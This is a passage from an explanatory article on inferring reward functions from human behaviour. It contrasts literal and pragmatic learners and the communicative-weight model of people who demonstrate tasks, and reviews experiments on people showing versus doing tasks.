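# Inferring preferences from people who act both to get what they want and to be understood

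## Inferring a reward function from behaviour, and what changes when the person knows it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a person's reward function from their behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or step, representing how much the person wants it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function and a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. This is easy for chess, where a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, but nobody has a ready list of numbers for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) presents IRL as the way round this difficulty, because people can demonstrate the task and the learner can infer a reward function that would explain what they did.

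Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit the computer scientist Stuart Russell with introducing IRL in 1998, but add that Rudolf Kalman had posed essentially the same problem in 1964 as "inverse optimal control". Economists had also been estimating preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

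Someone driving to work has no reason to care what an algorithm will infer from the route. But someone showing a household robot how to load a dishwasher knows that the robot is watching and wants it to learn, so she may place the plates more carefully than she ever would alone. She is acting both to load the dishwasher and to teach the robot, and a learner that accounts for only one of these motives may misread her.

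### States, actions and the value of an action

IRL researchers usually describe the person's situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the ways things can be), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

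The reward for a single step is a poor guide to whether the step was sensible. Somebody walking to a café gains nothing from the first twenty metres. The useful quantity is the Q-value of an action, which is the total discounted reward the person can expect if she takes that action now and acts optimally ever after:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, and E is an average over the possible next states.

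In IRL the learner knows everything about this process except the reward function and, in some versions, the transition probabilities. It starts from a prior, a probability for each candidate reward function r before any observation. After observing behaviour D, a list of states and the actions the person took in them, it applies Bayes' rule:

P(r | D) ∝ P(D | r) · P(r)

The posterior probability of a reward function r is proportional to its prior probability times P(D | r), the probability that a person with that reward function would produce the observed behaviour D. P(D | r) is a model of the person, and almost all the disputes in the later sections are about which model to use.

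### The Boltzmann model

If the learner assumed perfect choice, one slip by the person would rule out her true reward function for good. The standard remedy is the Boltzmann model, a model of noisy choice in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

P(a | s, r) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

The sum in the denominator runs over the actions available in s. For a whole demonstration, the learner multiplies these probabilities across the steps. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the person favours better actions, and some papers use its inverse, the temperature τ. Suppose two actions have Q-values of 10 and 8. The person takes the better one about 88% of the time when β = 1 and about 55% of the time when β = 0.1. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1.

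Two different arguments lead to the exponential formula. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it as the maximum-entropy distribution (roughly, the one that assumes least) for a person who on average settles for a choice within some margin of the best. In economists' models, the person always picks her best option, but the observer can't see part of what she cares about. If those unseen parts follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, her choices look to the observer exactly like Boltzmann choices. So β can measure either her sloppiness or the observer's ignorance, and we can't tell which from the formula alone.

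Noise of this kind can help the learner. A person who always takes the better of two actions reveals which one she prefers, but not by how much. If the learner knows β, it can infer a slight preference from a Boltzmann chooser who takes the better action 55% of the time, and a strong preference from one who takes it 99% of the time. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that Boltzmann behaviour can be arbitrarily more informative about reward than perfectly rational behaviour.

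### Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Even unlimited data will not usually identify a single reward function. The simplest example, which *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) mentions, is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every action equally good and so any behaviour optimal. The Boltzmann model rules out this case, because it predicts that a person with nothing to gain would choose at random, and most people visibly do not, but it does not rule out subtler cases.

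One ambiguity is the scale of the rewards. The formula contains only the product of β and the Q-value, so doubling a person's rewards and halving her β leaves her behaviour unchanged. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, lists this among the basic limits on what choices can reveal. To infer how much somebody cares, a learner must first assume how noisy her choices are, or vice versa.

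Another is potential shaping. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ like this:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential shaping in effect adds a bonus when the person enters a state and subtracts it when they leave. Along any path the bonuses and subtractions cancel, apart from a term fixed by the starting point, so no choice changes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that a Boltzmann chooser's complete policy, with β known, determines the reward function only up to potential shaping and shifts of reward between an action's possible results that leave the action's average reward the same.

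This ambiguity is harmless if the robot will act in the same environment, because the reward functions that fit the person's behaviour all lead to the same behaviour there. It can be serious if the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues show that when the new environment responds differently to actions, the learnt reward may be essentially unconstrained, though that result requires rewards that depend on the state in which an action ends. Watching one person in several environments rules out more reward functions. A person who chooses her demonstrations with the robot's uncertainty in mind may also help rule them out.

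### One formula for many kinds of evidence

People also reveal what they want in ways other than demonstrations, and Jeon and colleagues extend the same model to these in a framework they call reward-rational choice. The learner treats any piece of human behaviour as a choice from a set of options and applies a "grounding", a rule that translates each option into something the robot could do, so that the reward function can score it. The person picks an option with a probability that rises exponentially with the reward of its translation, again with β in the exponent, and the learner updates by Bayes' rule as before. When a person compares two trajectories (complete courses of robot behaviour), the options are those two and need no translation. For a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories she might have shown. When she pushes a robot arm off its course, the options are all the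 pushes she might have given, each translated into the original motion bent smoothly to pass through the new point. When she switches the robot off, her other option was to leave it alone, so her choice is evidence that its plan was worse than stopping.

Jeon and colleagues distinguish information that people communicate on purpose from information that they leak. For example, a robot may infer from a carpet without footprints that people avoid walking there. But their formula treats a demonstration the same way whether or not the person meant to communicate something by it. The learner scores the demonstration by the reward of the trajectory itself and doesn't consider what the person expected the robot to conclude from it.

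### When the person knows that the robot is learning

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the objection with a cup of coffee. Standard IRL assumes that the person acts optimally in isolation, as if no robot existed. But making coffee efficiently while a robot looks on is an inefficient way to teach it to make coffee. A sensible teacher would stop to show where the spare supplies are and what to do if somebody leaves the pot on the hotplate, and a learner that takes every action as an efficient step towards coffee has no place for such detours. (Their own proposal, now often called an assistance game, has human and robot share one reward function that only the human knows.)

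*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives a smaller example, in which a robot knows that walking on pavement is always allowed but doesn't know whether walking on grass is. The robot watches a person take the pavement to a goal and must work out from this whether grass is allowed too.

That depends on what sort of person she is. A literal human pursues reward without regard to what an observer will infer. If grass is forbidden she keeps to the pavement, and if grass is allowed she is equally likely to take either surface, since both get her there. A literal robot is a learner that interprets behaviour as coming from a literal human. Give the two possibilities even odds at the start. Pavement was certain if grass is forbidden and had a probability of one half if grass is allowed, so the robot's belief that grass is forbidden becomes

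(½ · 1) / (½ · 1 + ½ · ½) = 2/3

If she had crossed the grass, the literal robot would have concluded at once that grass is allowed. A pedagogic human chooses her actions partly or wholly for what a literal observer will infer from them. In Milli and Dragan's example, she always walks on the grass when it is allowed, because the robot then learns that it is. A pragmatic robot (Milli and Dragan call it the pedagogic robot) interprets behaviour as coming from a pedagogic human. When it sees her on the pavement, it infers that she would have walked on the grass if she were allowed to, so it assigns probability 1 to grass being forbidden.

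When a person takes the pavement, the literal robot moderately suspects that grass is not allowed, while the pragmatic robot is certain of it. Each robot is right about the kind of person it assumes but can go wrong about the other kind. If a pedagogic human takes the pavement, the literal robot misses the hint and is less sure than it could be. A literal human takes the pavement half the time even when grass is allowed, and the pragmatic robot then becomes certain of something false. Under Bayes' rule, no later evidence can lower a belief of exactly 1.

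That certainty comes from the word "always". Milli and Dragan also give a less strict rule, under which the pedagogic human picks each demonstration with a probability proportional to how strongly it would make the literal robot believe the truth. When grass is allowed, that belief is 1 if she crosses the grass and 1/3 if she keeps to the pavement, so she crosses the grass three times in four. A pragmatic robot that knows this and sees her on the pavement believes with probability 4/5 that grass is forbidden. If she now plans for that robot, and the robot allows for her doing so, its belief rises to 6/7, and after another round to 8/9. The pragmatic robot's conclusion depends on how hard it assumes she is trying to be informative and how many rounds of this reasoning it assumes she does, neither of which it can observe. She usually has other aims besides being informative. In the models that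 researchers fit to real demonstrations, she also cares about the task, and a communicative weight κ sets how much task reward she will give up to improve the observer's belief.

Chan and colleagues give a general reason to worry about such mistakes. They simulated people with systematic biases, such as short-sightedness and undue optimism, and found that a learner that treated these people as just noisy could do worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. They did not test teaching, but a person who goes out of her way to be understood also departs systematically from the Boltzmann model, and adjusting β will not in general capture the departure.

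### Where the idea comes from

Robotics borrowed this style of reasoning from cognitive science. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), which studies how people demonstrate things to one another, builds on two lines of work. One is the Bayesian account of teaching developed by Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths, in which a teacher picks the examples most likely to lead a learner to the right hypothesis, and the learner assumes the teacher did so when drawing conclusions. The other is the rational speech act model, which applies the same logic to language. If a friend says they ate "some of the pizza" in the fridge, the literal meaning allows that they ate all of it. The listener still expects leftovers, because a friend who had finished the pizza and wanted to be informative would have said "all".

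In such models, a party at each level above the lowest assumes that the other party reasons at the level below. The lowest level is a literal actor, the next is an observer who assumes a literal actor, the next is an actor who plans for that observer, and so on.

Reasoning about what a person means can start from a sentence's conventional meaning, but an action has only its ordinary purpose, which Ho and colleagues treat as its literal meaning. An instruction is also nearly always an attempt to communicate, so Jeon and colleagues can show that reward-rational choice, applied to instructions, is equivalent to the rational speech act model. For example, a robot told not to go into the water will not simply stand still, because a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. By contrast, someone walking along the pavement may be trying to communicate or may just be going somewhere.

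Researchers disagree about how a learner should handle that doubt. Some want it to model communicative intent, since the actions of a person who is trying to be understood carry more information than a literal reading recovers. Others hold that it should read people literally even when they may be teaching, because false certainty does more harm than a missed hint. Those who favour modelling intent also disagree about its form, particularly about whether communication is a separate goal that people add to the task or a result of wanting the robot to do well.

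## The view that people add a communicative goal to the task

A father tying his daughter's shoes while she watches wants the shoes tied and wants her to learn how to tie them. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues call planning to get the shoes tied "instrumental" and planning to change what the daughter believes "belief-directed". In their view, a person who demonstrates something plans for both at once, so a model of that person needs terms for the task and the observer's belief, and a weight that sets their relative importance.

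The main reason to give communication its own term is that its strength can change while the task stays the same. When the father is late for work, he ties the same shoes without the slow, exaggerated loops, though he wants them tied just as much. A learner that can adjust only his reward function would have to attribute the slow loops to a liking for them or to clumsiness.

A separate term for the communicative goal also covers people who want to be understood but are not teaching anyone a task. Ho and colleagues' examples are giving roses on Valentine's Day and asking a very technical question at a department seminar. With a different goal for what others believe, the same model can describe someone who wants to hide what they are after. A learner that uses the model can still represent a literal human by setting the weight on the communicative term to zero.

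### Legible robot motion

Roboticists found an early version of this trade-off with the roles reversed, where the robot knew the goal and a person had to guess it. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion, which matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, from legible motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out early and with confidence. The paper's experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict. Suppose a robot arm reaches for the object on the right of two on a table. The straight path is predictable, but for much of the way the arm could be heading for either object. Swinging the arm out to the right looks odd, but it lets the observer rule out the left-hand object almost at once.

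Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), gave the robot a score to maximise. Each path has a cost C, for which they use half the squared speed summed over the movement, so the cheapest path runs straight to the goal. They assume that the observer expects cheap paths, with a probability that falls exponentially as the cost rises. This is the Boltzmann model again, with cost in place of reward. Once the observer has seen the arm get as far as some point, a goal seems likely if going there by way of that point costs little more than going there directly. The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal over the whole movement, and counts early moments for more:

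Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) · (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt

Here T is the total time. Maximising this score alone turned out to have no natural stopping point. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that with two goals and this cost, swinging a little wider always raises the score. A real observer gives up on the model's reasoning long before that and may decide that the robot is broken or wants neither object. So they put a cap on C. Once the path reaches the cap, the optimisation climbs the slope of

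Legibility − λ · C

where λ is the price of an extra unit of path cost. The robot is now trading being understood against getting there cheaply.

To see where the cap should lie, Dragan and Srinivasa analysed responses from 297 people. Each person watched a slow video of a dot heading for one of two goals and stopped it when they felt sure which goal it was. Legibility rose with the cap up to a value of 40 and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. Those who saw the path with a cap of 320 were less confident than those who saw the path with a cap of 40, and more inclined to think the dot was going to neither goal. The models of human teaching below mostly leave this limit out, because their observer considers only a fixed list of reward functions and cannot conclude that the person wants something else.

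### Choosing the most convincing demonstration

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, modelled how people teach a reward function. They start from a literal human who follows the Boltzmann model. For every trajectory j, they work out how strongly a literal observer would believe in the true reward function r after seeing it. The teacher then picks a trajectory with probability

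P(j | r) = P_literal(r | j)^α / Σ P_literal(r | j′)^α

where the sum runs over all the trajectories that the teacher could show. Call the exponent α the teacher's sharpness. At sharpness 0 the teacher picks at random, and as sharpness grows she settles on whichever trajectory is most convincing. At sharpness 1 the formula is the less strict rule from the pavement example, under which the person crosses the grass three times in four. At sharpness 2 she would cross it nine times in ten.

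Ho and colleagues illustrate the idea with a teacher who wants to convey "even numbers" by example. The sequences 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202 are equally likely to be drawn at random, with replacement, from a finite list of even numbers. But a learner who sees 2, 2, 2 will probably conclude that the concept is "the number 2".

The same reasoning separates two routes that both end at the goal. Ho and colleagues prove this for a small grid with two possible goals, X and Y, where two equally short routes lead to X but somebody making for Y is more likely to stray onto one of them. Say that a person heading for X takes each route with probability 0.45, and that a person heading for Y strays onto the inner route with probability 0.05 and the outer one with probability 0.01. A literal observer then believes in X with probability 0.90 after the inner route and 0.98 after the outer route. A teacher choosing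 between the two takes the outer route 52% of the time at sharpness 1 and 84% of the time at sharpness 20. (When Ho and colleagues fitted the model to people who were showing eight different reward functions, the best sharpness ranged from 1 to 20.)

This formula has no separate term for task reward, which matters only through the observer's model of what a literal human would do. The teacher is equally likely to give either of two demonstrations that leave the observer equally convinced, even if one earns her ten points less. Sometimes she can step towards her goal, step back with a move that reveals nothing about it, and step forward again, making her goal clearer each time. The formula doesn't penalize this repetition. In practice, the program limits it by considering only trajectories up to a maximum length, which was between 7 and 11 steps in the fits, and by leaving out any trajectory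 that a literal human would be very unlikely to take under every candidate reward function.

The sharpness α is the teacher's rationality parameter. Since b^α equals exp(α · ln b), she is a Boltzmann chooser who values only the logarithm of the observer's belief b, so α doesn't balance the task against communication either.

### Task reward plus a weighted change in belief

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, put the task back in. At each step their pedagogic human receives

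r*(s, a, s′) + κ · [b′(r*) − b(r*)]

Here r* is her true reward function, and b(r*) and b′(r*) are the literal observer's belief in it before and after the step. The communicative weight κ is how many points of task reward a full unit of belief is worth to her. *Communication in Action* keeps this formula but writes the weight as β, which is easy to confuse with the rationality parameter.

Since the observer's belief now affects her reward, she has to plan for it as well as for the world. The state of her decision problem becomes a pair (s, b), the state of the world together with everything the literal observer currently believes. Each action changes both. The world changes with its usual probabilities, and the observer's belief in every candidate r changes by Bayes' rule:

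b′(r) ∝ P(a | s, r) · P(s′ | s, a, r) · b(r)

The factor P(a | s, r) comes from the Boltzmann model of a literal human. The value of an action to the pedagogic human is then

Q_show(s, b, a) = E[ r*(s, a, s′) + κ · (b′(r*) − b(r*)) + γ · max over a′ of Q_show(s′, b′, a′) ]

and she picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q_show / τ).

Planning over pairs allows for behaviour that the 2016 model handled badly or not at all. A literal human who returns to the same spot has the same chance of taking each action as before. Someone who is showing may step onto a coloured tile the first time, to prove that it is safe, and walk past it the second time because the observer already knows. Ho and colleagues found repeated, deliberately ordered moves of this kind in their earlier data. The new model also works when actions have results that depend on chance. A teacher who fixes a whole trajectory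 in advance has no plan for a step that goes wrong, but one who plans over pairs can choose the next action from the current state of the world and the observer's current beliefs.

Something simple happens to the belief terms when there is no discounting. Over a demonstration of T steps they add up to

κ(b₁ − b₀) + κ(b₂ − b₁) + … + κ(b_T − b_T₋₁) = κ(b_T − b₀)

Every belief between the start and the end is added once and subtracted once, so only the final belief counts. She can temporarily mislead the observer without penalty, as long as she corrects the observer's belief by the end. She also no longer benefits from looping endlessly, because communication gives her a total reward of at most κ(1 − b₀) however many laps she does, and each lap incurs the task's usual penalty.

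These terms affect what the demonstrator chooses, even though they look like potential shaping, which changes no choices. She keeps the last bonus because the demonstration stops before she has to give it back, and that bonus depends on the observer's final beliefs, which differ between demonstrations.

With discounting, it also matters when the observer's belief rises. Ho and colleagues used a discount rate of 0.9 for the showing person in their 2018 simulations. At that rate, raising the observer's belief by 0.4 is worth 0.4κ on the first step but only about 0.15κ on the tenth. The person therefore prefers to make things clear early, which is similar to what the legibility score rewards a robot for doing.

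### What the communicative weight does

Suppose a woman wants a robot to know that it may drive over her rug. The rug lies off her direct route to the door. Going straight to the door tells the robot almost nothing, so take its belief that the rug is allowed as staying at 0.5. Walking over the rug on the way costs her 2 points of time and effort and lifts the belief to 0.9. Without discounting, the detour is worth

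κ · (0.9 − 0.5) − 2 = 0.4κ − 2

more to her than the direct route. It pays only if κ is greater than 5. With κ = 10 the advantage is 2 points, and at temperature τ = 1 she makes the detour with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. The table gives the probability of the detour for other values.

| | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| κ = 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
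| κ = 10 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| κ = 20 | >0.99 | >0.99 | 0.82 |

κ decides which route she favours, and τ decides how reliably she takes the one she favours. Raising τ brings every probability closer to one half but never past it. So a learner that has only τ to adjust can explain an occasional detour as a slip, but it has no way to explain a woman who walks over the rug nearly every time.

At κ = 0 she is a literal human. She also acts like one at any κ if the observer learns nothing from her actions, for instance because the observer thinks that people act almost at random. Her actions then can't improve the observer's beliefs, so she has no reason to pursue anything but the task.

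At a very large κ, the task only breaks ties. She accepts a detour of any length for the slightest gain in the observer's belief. This resembles a very sharp teacher in the 2016 model, but the two models measure belief differently. For the 2016 teacher, moving the observer's belief from 0.01 to 0.1 is worth as much as moving it from 0.1 to 1, because each move multiplies the belief by ten. Under the κ model, the first move is worth a tenth as much as the second.

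In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues simulated one task with the weight set to 10. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, stepping on a dangerous tile lost 2, and the observer began with equal belief in eight reward functions. Raising the observer's belief in the true reward function from 1/8 to 1 was therefore worth 8.75 points, so the simulated person would step on up to four dangerous tiles to achieve this.

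### How an observer inverts the model

A pragmatic observer tracks both its own belief about what the person wants and the belief that a literal observer would hold at the same moment. The person chooses her actions to influence the literal observer's belief. When she acts, the pragmatic observer calculates how likely a pedagogic human with each candidate reward function would have been to take that action, given the state of the world and the literal observer's belief before the action. It multiplies its own probability for each reward function by this likelihood and by the probability of what happened next, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Then it updates the literal observer's belief by the ordinary rule. It can do this without knowing what she wants, because a literal observer would draw the same conclusions from the same actions whatever her true reward function is.

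In the rug example, keep κ = 10 and τ = 1, and suppose that the woman loses a further 2.3 points by stepping on the rug if she minds people walking on it. (With that loss, a literal robot that also assumes τ = 1 arrives at the belief of 0.9.) If she doesn't mind, she makes the detour across the rug with probability 0.88. If she does mind, she loses 4.3 points by making the detour and another 4 because it lowers the literal robot's belief in the truth from 0.5 to 0.1. She would then make the detour about once in 4,000 times. So a pragmatic robot that sees her cross the rug is more than 99.9% sure that the rug is allowed, while the literal robot is 90% sure.

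The two robots differ more when she walks straight to the door. The literal robot learns almost nothing from this. The pragmatic robot reasons that she would probably have crossed the rug if it were allowed, so its belief that the rug is allowed drops to about 0.11. If her κ is 0, this is a mistake, because she would usually have gone straight to the door whether or not the rug was allowed.

### Why a pointless action becomes evidence

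Ho and colleagues describe a cyclist who takes her hands off the handlebars. The movement achieves nothing in itself, but it shows a friend who is riding beside her and watching that she can balance without her hands. Ho and colleagues explain how this works in two parts, which they call deviation attribution and inferential amplification, and they apply their account to experiments that other researchers had run with children.

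In an experiment that Butler and Markman published in 2012, an adult tidying a table put a block called a "blicket" down on some paperclips, which stuck to it. The adult's goal was plainly to put things away, which putting the block on the paperclips did not serve. A literal observer must therefore treat the action as noise. It still learns something from seeing the paperclips stick, but they might have stuck for some other reason.

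If the adult first says "Look, watch this", a pragmatic observer can explain the odd action as an attempt to inform somebody (deviation attribution). The observer can also reason that an adult who wanted to teach the truth would not have chosen an action that suggests blickets are magnetic unless they are (inferential amplification). This strengthens the evidence from the sticking paperclips. Four-year-olds who heard "Look, watch this" later explored the blickets more than those who saw the adult place the block silently, or drop it and say "Oops!".

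A pragmatic reading of an action still has to build on a literal one. In a study by Király, Csibra and Gergely (2013), infants watched an adult switch on a light by touching it with her head. If her hands are free, a literal observer sees either a mistake or weak evidence that the head works better, and a pragmatic observer treats that weak evidence as strong. If her hands are busy holding a blanket around her, she has no other way to do it, so her action shows that she wants the light on but not that heads are better than hands. A pragmatic observer then becomes surer only that the light should be on. Consistent with this, the infants copied the head touch more when her hands had been free, but only if she had first got their attention.

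In one of Hernik and Csibra's 2015 studies, an adult addressed the infant, put an upturned flower pot over a banana, and lifted the pot to reveal the same banana. The infants showed no sign of having learnt what the pot was for. The model predicts this result. Even a literal observer would have learnt nothing from the demonstration, so there was nothing to amplify.

In these experiments, the adult's words or glances made it clear whether she was trying to communicate. Someone who walks over a rug may give no such sign. For that case, Ho and colleagues describe an observer that is unsure whether the person means to inform anyone and infers this together with what the person wants. The observer can treat very informative behaviour as evidence that the person is trying to be informative, but its conclusions depend on how likely it thought this was beforehand.

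### The cost of planning over beliefs

One objection is that nobody could do this much planning. The person would need a plan for every combination of her location and the observer's belief. That belief is continuous, and with eight candidate reward functions it has seven dimensions. Ho and colleagues accept that reasoning about other minds and planning ahead are each computationally demanding, as is combining them.

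Their main reply is that they are describing the problem people solve, not the steps they take to solve it. A person may reach a good demonstration by habit or by shortcuts, and the model would still predict what she does. They suggest that methods that make ordinary planning manageable, such as grouping small actions into larger ones and ignoring irrelevant detail, may also work for planning over beliefs. They also stop after a few levels of reasoning about reasoning because, they argue, models of this kind get their predictive power from the first few.

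Ho and colleagues devised their own shortcuts for computing predictions. In 2018 they replaced the continuous space of beliefs with a finite set of points. They couldn't use the usual methods for planning under uncertainty, which rely on a mathematical property that may not hold when the belief belongs to someone other than the planner. For *Communication in Action* they kept only the beliefs that an observer was likely to reach, moved each new belief to the nearest one in that set, and solved the simplified problem exactly. The set doesn't depend on which reward function the person is trying to convey, so they could reuse it for each one.

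This is a reasonable defence of the model as psychology. It is less helpful for designing robots, because a pragmatic robot has to actually compute what a pedagogic human would do under every reward function it considers. Ho and colleagues did this for small grids with eight candidate reward functions, or with two possible ways for the world to work. A household robot would have to consider far more candidates, and the set of possible beliefs grows quickly with their number.

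### Is κ just a free parameter?

The other objection is that a model with an extra parameter will always fit better, and that κ could account for any behaviour that the task doesn't explain. The literal human is a special case of Ho and colleagues' model, so they test whether the extra parameters improve the fit by more than chance would. In their first experiment, the improvement was significant for people asked to show a task but not for people asked only to do it. The fitted weight averaged 5.31 in the showing group. It still averaged 2.55 in the other group, so it probably reflects some quirks unrelated to communication.

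κ also has less freedom than the objection suggests. It can favour an action only in proportion to how far that action, and what follows it, would move a literal observer towards the truth. If the woman hops on one leg to the door, and hopping is equally unlikely whatever she thinks about the rug, no value of κ makes the hopping more probable. The fit depends just as much on whether the literal observer in the model resembles the one that the person has in mind. That observer has parameters too, including how noisy it takes people to be, and Ho and colleagues fit those alongside κ.

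It is harder to say what κ stands for. The belief term counts only the observer's belief in the exact true reward function, so a person gains no more from an observer who has one harmless detail wrong than from one who has everything wrong. People usually want an observer to learn something because the observer will use it. Ho and colleagues point out that a person who wanted to convey only the immediate task would do best to do it and let the learner copy her, so they had people teach which colours were safe, knowledge that a partner could use on a different grid. They told the people in the showing group that the partner's points on that grid would count towards their own bonus. Those people had a financial reason to be clear as well as any wish to be understood, and we can't tell these motives apart from the κ model's better fit in that group.

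## Experiments on people who show a task instead of only doing it

To test whether people give up reward in order to be understood, experimenters usually give everyone the same task and tell half of them that someone will watch and learn from it. If the two groups move differently, the cause must be either the wish to inform the watcher or the instructions and payments the experimenters used to create that wish.

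### Two routes to the same goal

Ho and colleagues tried this in 2016 with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each of the 59 participants in the analysis moved around a small grid with three possible goals, marked %, # and &. In each round one goal held the reward, and the participants knew which. Those in the "Do" group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. Those in the "Show" group earned a bonus based on the performance of a partner who would see their moves but didn't know where the reward was.

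A person heading for & could go up and then right, or right and then up. Going right first also looks like the start of a trip to #, so the 2016 model predicts that a teacher will go up first. For & and %, where the routes differed in this way, people in the Show group took the more revealing route in an average of 1.82 rounds out of three, compared with 1.05 in the Do group. The Show group took it more often even though both routes eventually reveal the goal, since the round ends there.

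The model also wrongly predicts no difference between the groups on the way to #. The Show group zigzagged towards it more often (0.83 rounds against 0.26). Ho and colleagues suggest that these people were trying to signal that they were heading "directly" for the goal. If so, they had an idea of what a watcher would find clear that isn't built into the model's literal observer.

### Safe and dangerous colours

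In their other 2016 experiment, Ho and colleagues had people teach a whole reward function. *Communication in Action* reanalysed the data in more detail, and Milli and Dragan later used it to test robots.

The player crosses a grid to a yellow goal, which ends the round. As in the simulation described earlier, reaching the goal earns 10 points and stepping on a dangerous tile loses 2. Each point was worth two cents. White tiles are always safe, and orange, purple and blue tiles can each be safe or dangerous, which gives eight possible reward functions. Everyone first practised on all eight, learning by trial which colours were dangerous and then using that knowledge on a new grid. Ho and colleagues then told each person which colours were safe and had them play one round for each reward function. They told only the Show group that another person would watch their moves, without seeing the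 points, and then play on a different grid. The analysis covers 58 people, 29 in each group.

People in the Do group mostly took efficient routes. People in the Show group walked over several safe colours on the way, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and stepped back and forth across the border between two safe colours. On average, they returned to a previously visited tile 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times in the Do group.

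The two groups did not differ detectably in the points they won, because the detours added only steps over safe tiles, which lose no points. A peer reviewer of Ho and colleagues' 2016 draft raised this as an objection. In the κ model, delay reduces the value of the reward only through discounting. At the discount rate that best fitted these people, about 0.93, reaching the goal one step later lowers that value by at most 0.7 of a point. So the weights estimated from this experiment depend heavily on how much the model assumes people dislike delay.

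Another reviewer asked whether the Show group had simply behaved more randomly. *Communication in Action* addresses this with the comparison of fits mentioned earlier, in which the literal human could be as noisy as the data required. If the κ model's extra parameters captured only noise, the total improvement in a group, measured as twice the gain in log-likelihood, would be close to the number of extra parameters, which the paper counts as three per person, or 87 for a group of 29. The improvement in the Do group was 100.78, which is consistent with chance (p = .15). In the Show group it was 391.60, far more than chance would produce. The Show group's wandering is therefore explained fairly well by a wish to inform someone, and not by random behavior.

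The Show group's average communicative weight was 5.31, which makes raising the observer's belief in the true reward function from 1/8 to certainty worth about 4.6 points, slightly more than the penalty for two dangerous tiles. The weight varied widely between people. The average's standard error was 1.35, which in a group of 29 implies a standard deviation of about 7, larger than the average. A robot that used the same weight κ for everybody would be wrong about most of them. People with a higher weight also tended to plan for an observer who reads more into each action (r = .50), so the weight alone doesn't describe how they taught.

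### What watchers learnt from the tiles

Ho and colleagues gave both sets of demonstrations to a standard IRL algorithm, in effect a literal robot. The algorithm could assign zero or any negative value to a colour, so its problem was harder than choosing among eight candidates. It still came closer to the true reward function with the Show group's demonstrations. The simulated observers in *Communication in Action*, including a literal one, also learnt more from that group. A robot can therefore benefit from people's teaching even if it doesn't assume they are teaching. Showing that people teach is not enough to show that a robot should assume they do, which makes it harder to choose between literal and pragmatic robots.

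Ho and colleagues then showed all 464 demonstrations to a new group of people, who judged whether each colour was safe and how confident they were. They told some of these observers that the demonstrator was deliberately communicating and said nothing about this to the others. Observers in both groups could see either a Do or a Show demonstration, so some were told that a demonstrator was communicating when she wasn't.

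Seeing a Show demonstration multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 1.5, and hearing that the behaviour was communicative multiplied them by about 1.14. The paper describes these as increases in accuracy, but the coefficients, 0.40 and 0.13, are in log odds. If observers were right 70% of the time, the first effect would raise their accuracy to 78% and the second would raise it to 73%.

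A Show demonstration raised observers' confidence by 3.34 points on the rating scale, and being told that the behaviour was communicative raised it by 3.57. The instruction therefore increased confidence at least as much as the better demonstrations did, but its gain in log odds was only about a third as large. This is a mild form of the overconfidence that critics of pragmatic robots worry about. However, observers who wrongly believed that a Do demonstration was communicative did not become detectably less accurate. The effect of the instruction did not differ significantly between the two kinds of demonstration (p = .52), although a modest difference could have gone undetected.

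### Taking a risk to make a point

In a second experiment, Ho and colleagues made players lose more points for informative actions. Players lost 1 point for each step and 10 for a red tile, and earned 50 for reaching the goal. Green "jumper" tiles could carry the player over the next tile. On some rounds the jumpers were strong, moving the player two tiles three times in four and one tile otherwise. On other rounds they were weak, with those probabilities reversed. All 80 demonstrators knew which kind they had. The 41 in the Show group also knew that a partner would have to say which kind it was, and that they themselves would win or lose 50 points depending on the partner's answer.

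Imagine a red tile just beyond a green one. Jumping towards the red tile loses 2.5 points on average if the jumper is strong and 7.5 if the jumper is weak, so someone who only wants to reach the goal is more likely to try the jump if they are strong. An observer who understands this can treat the attempt itself as evidence that the jumper is strong.

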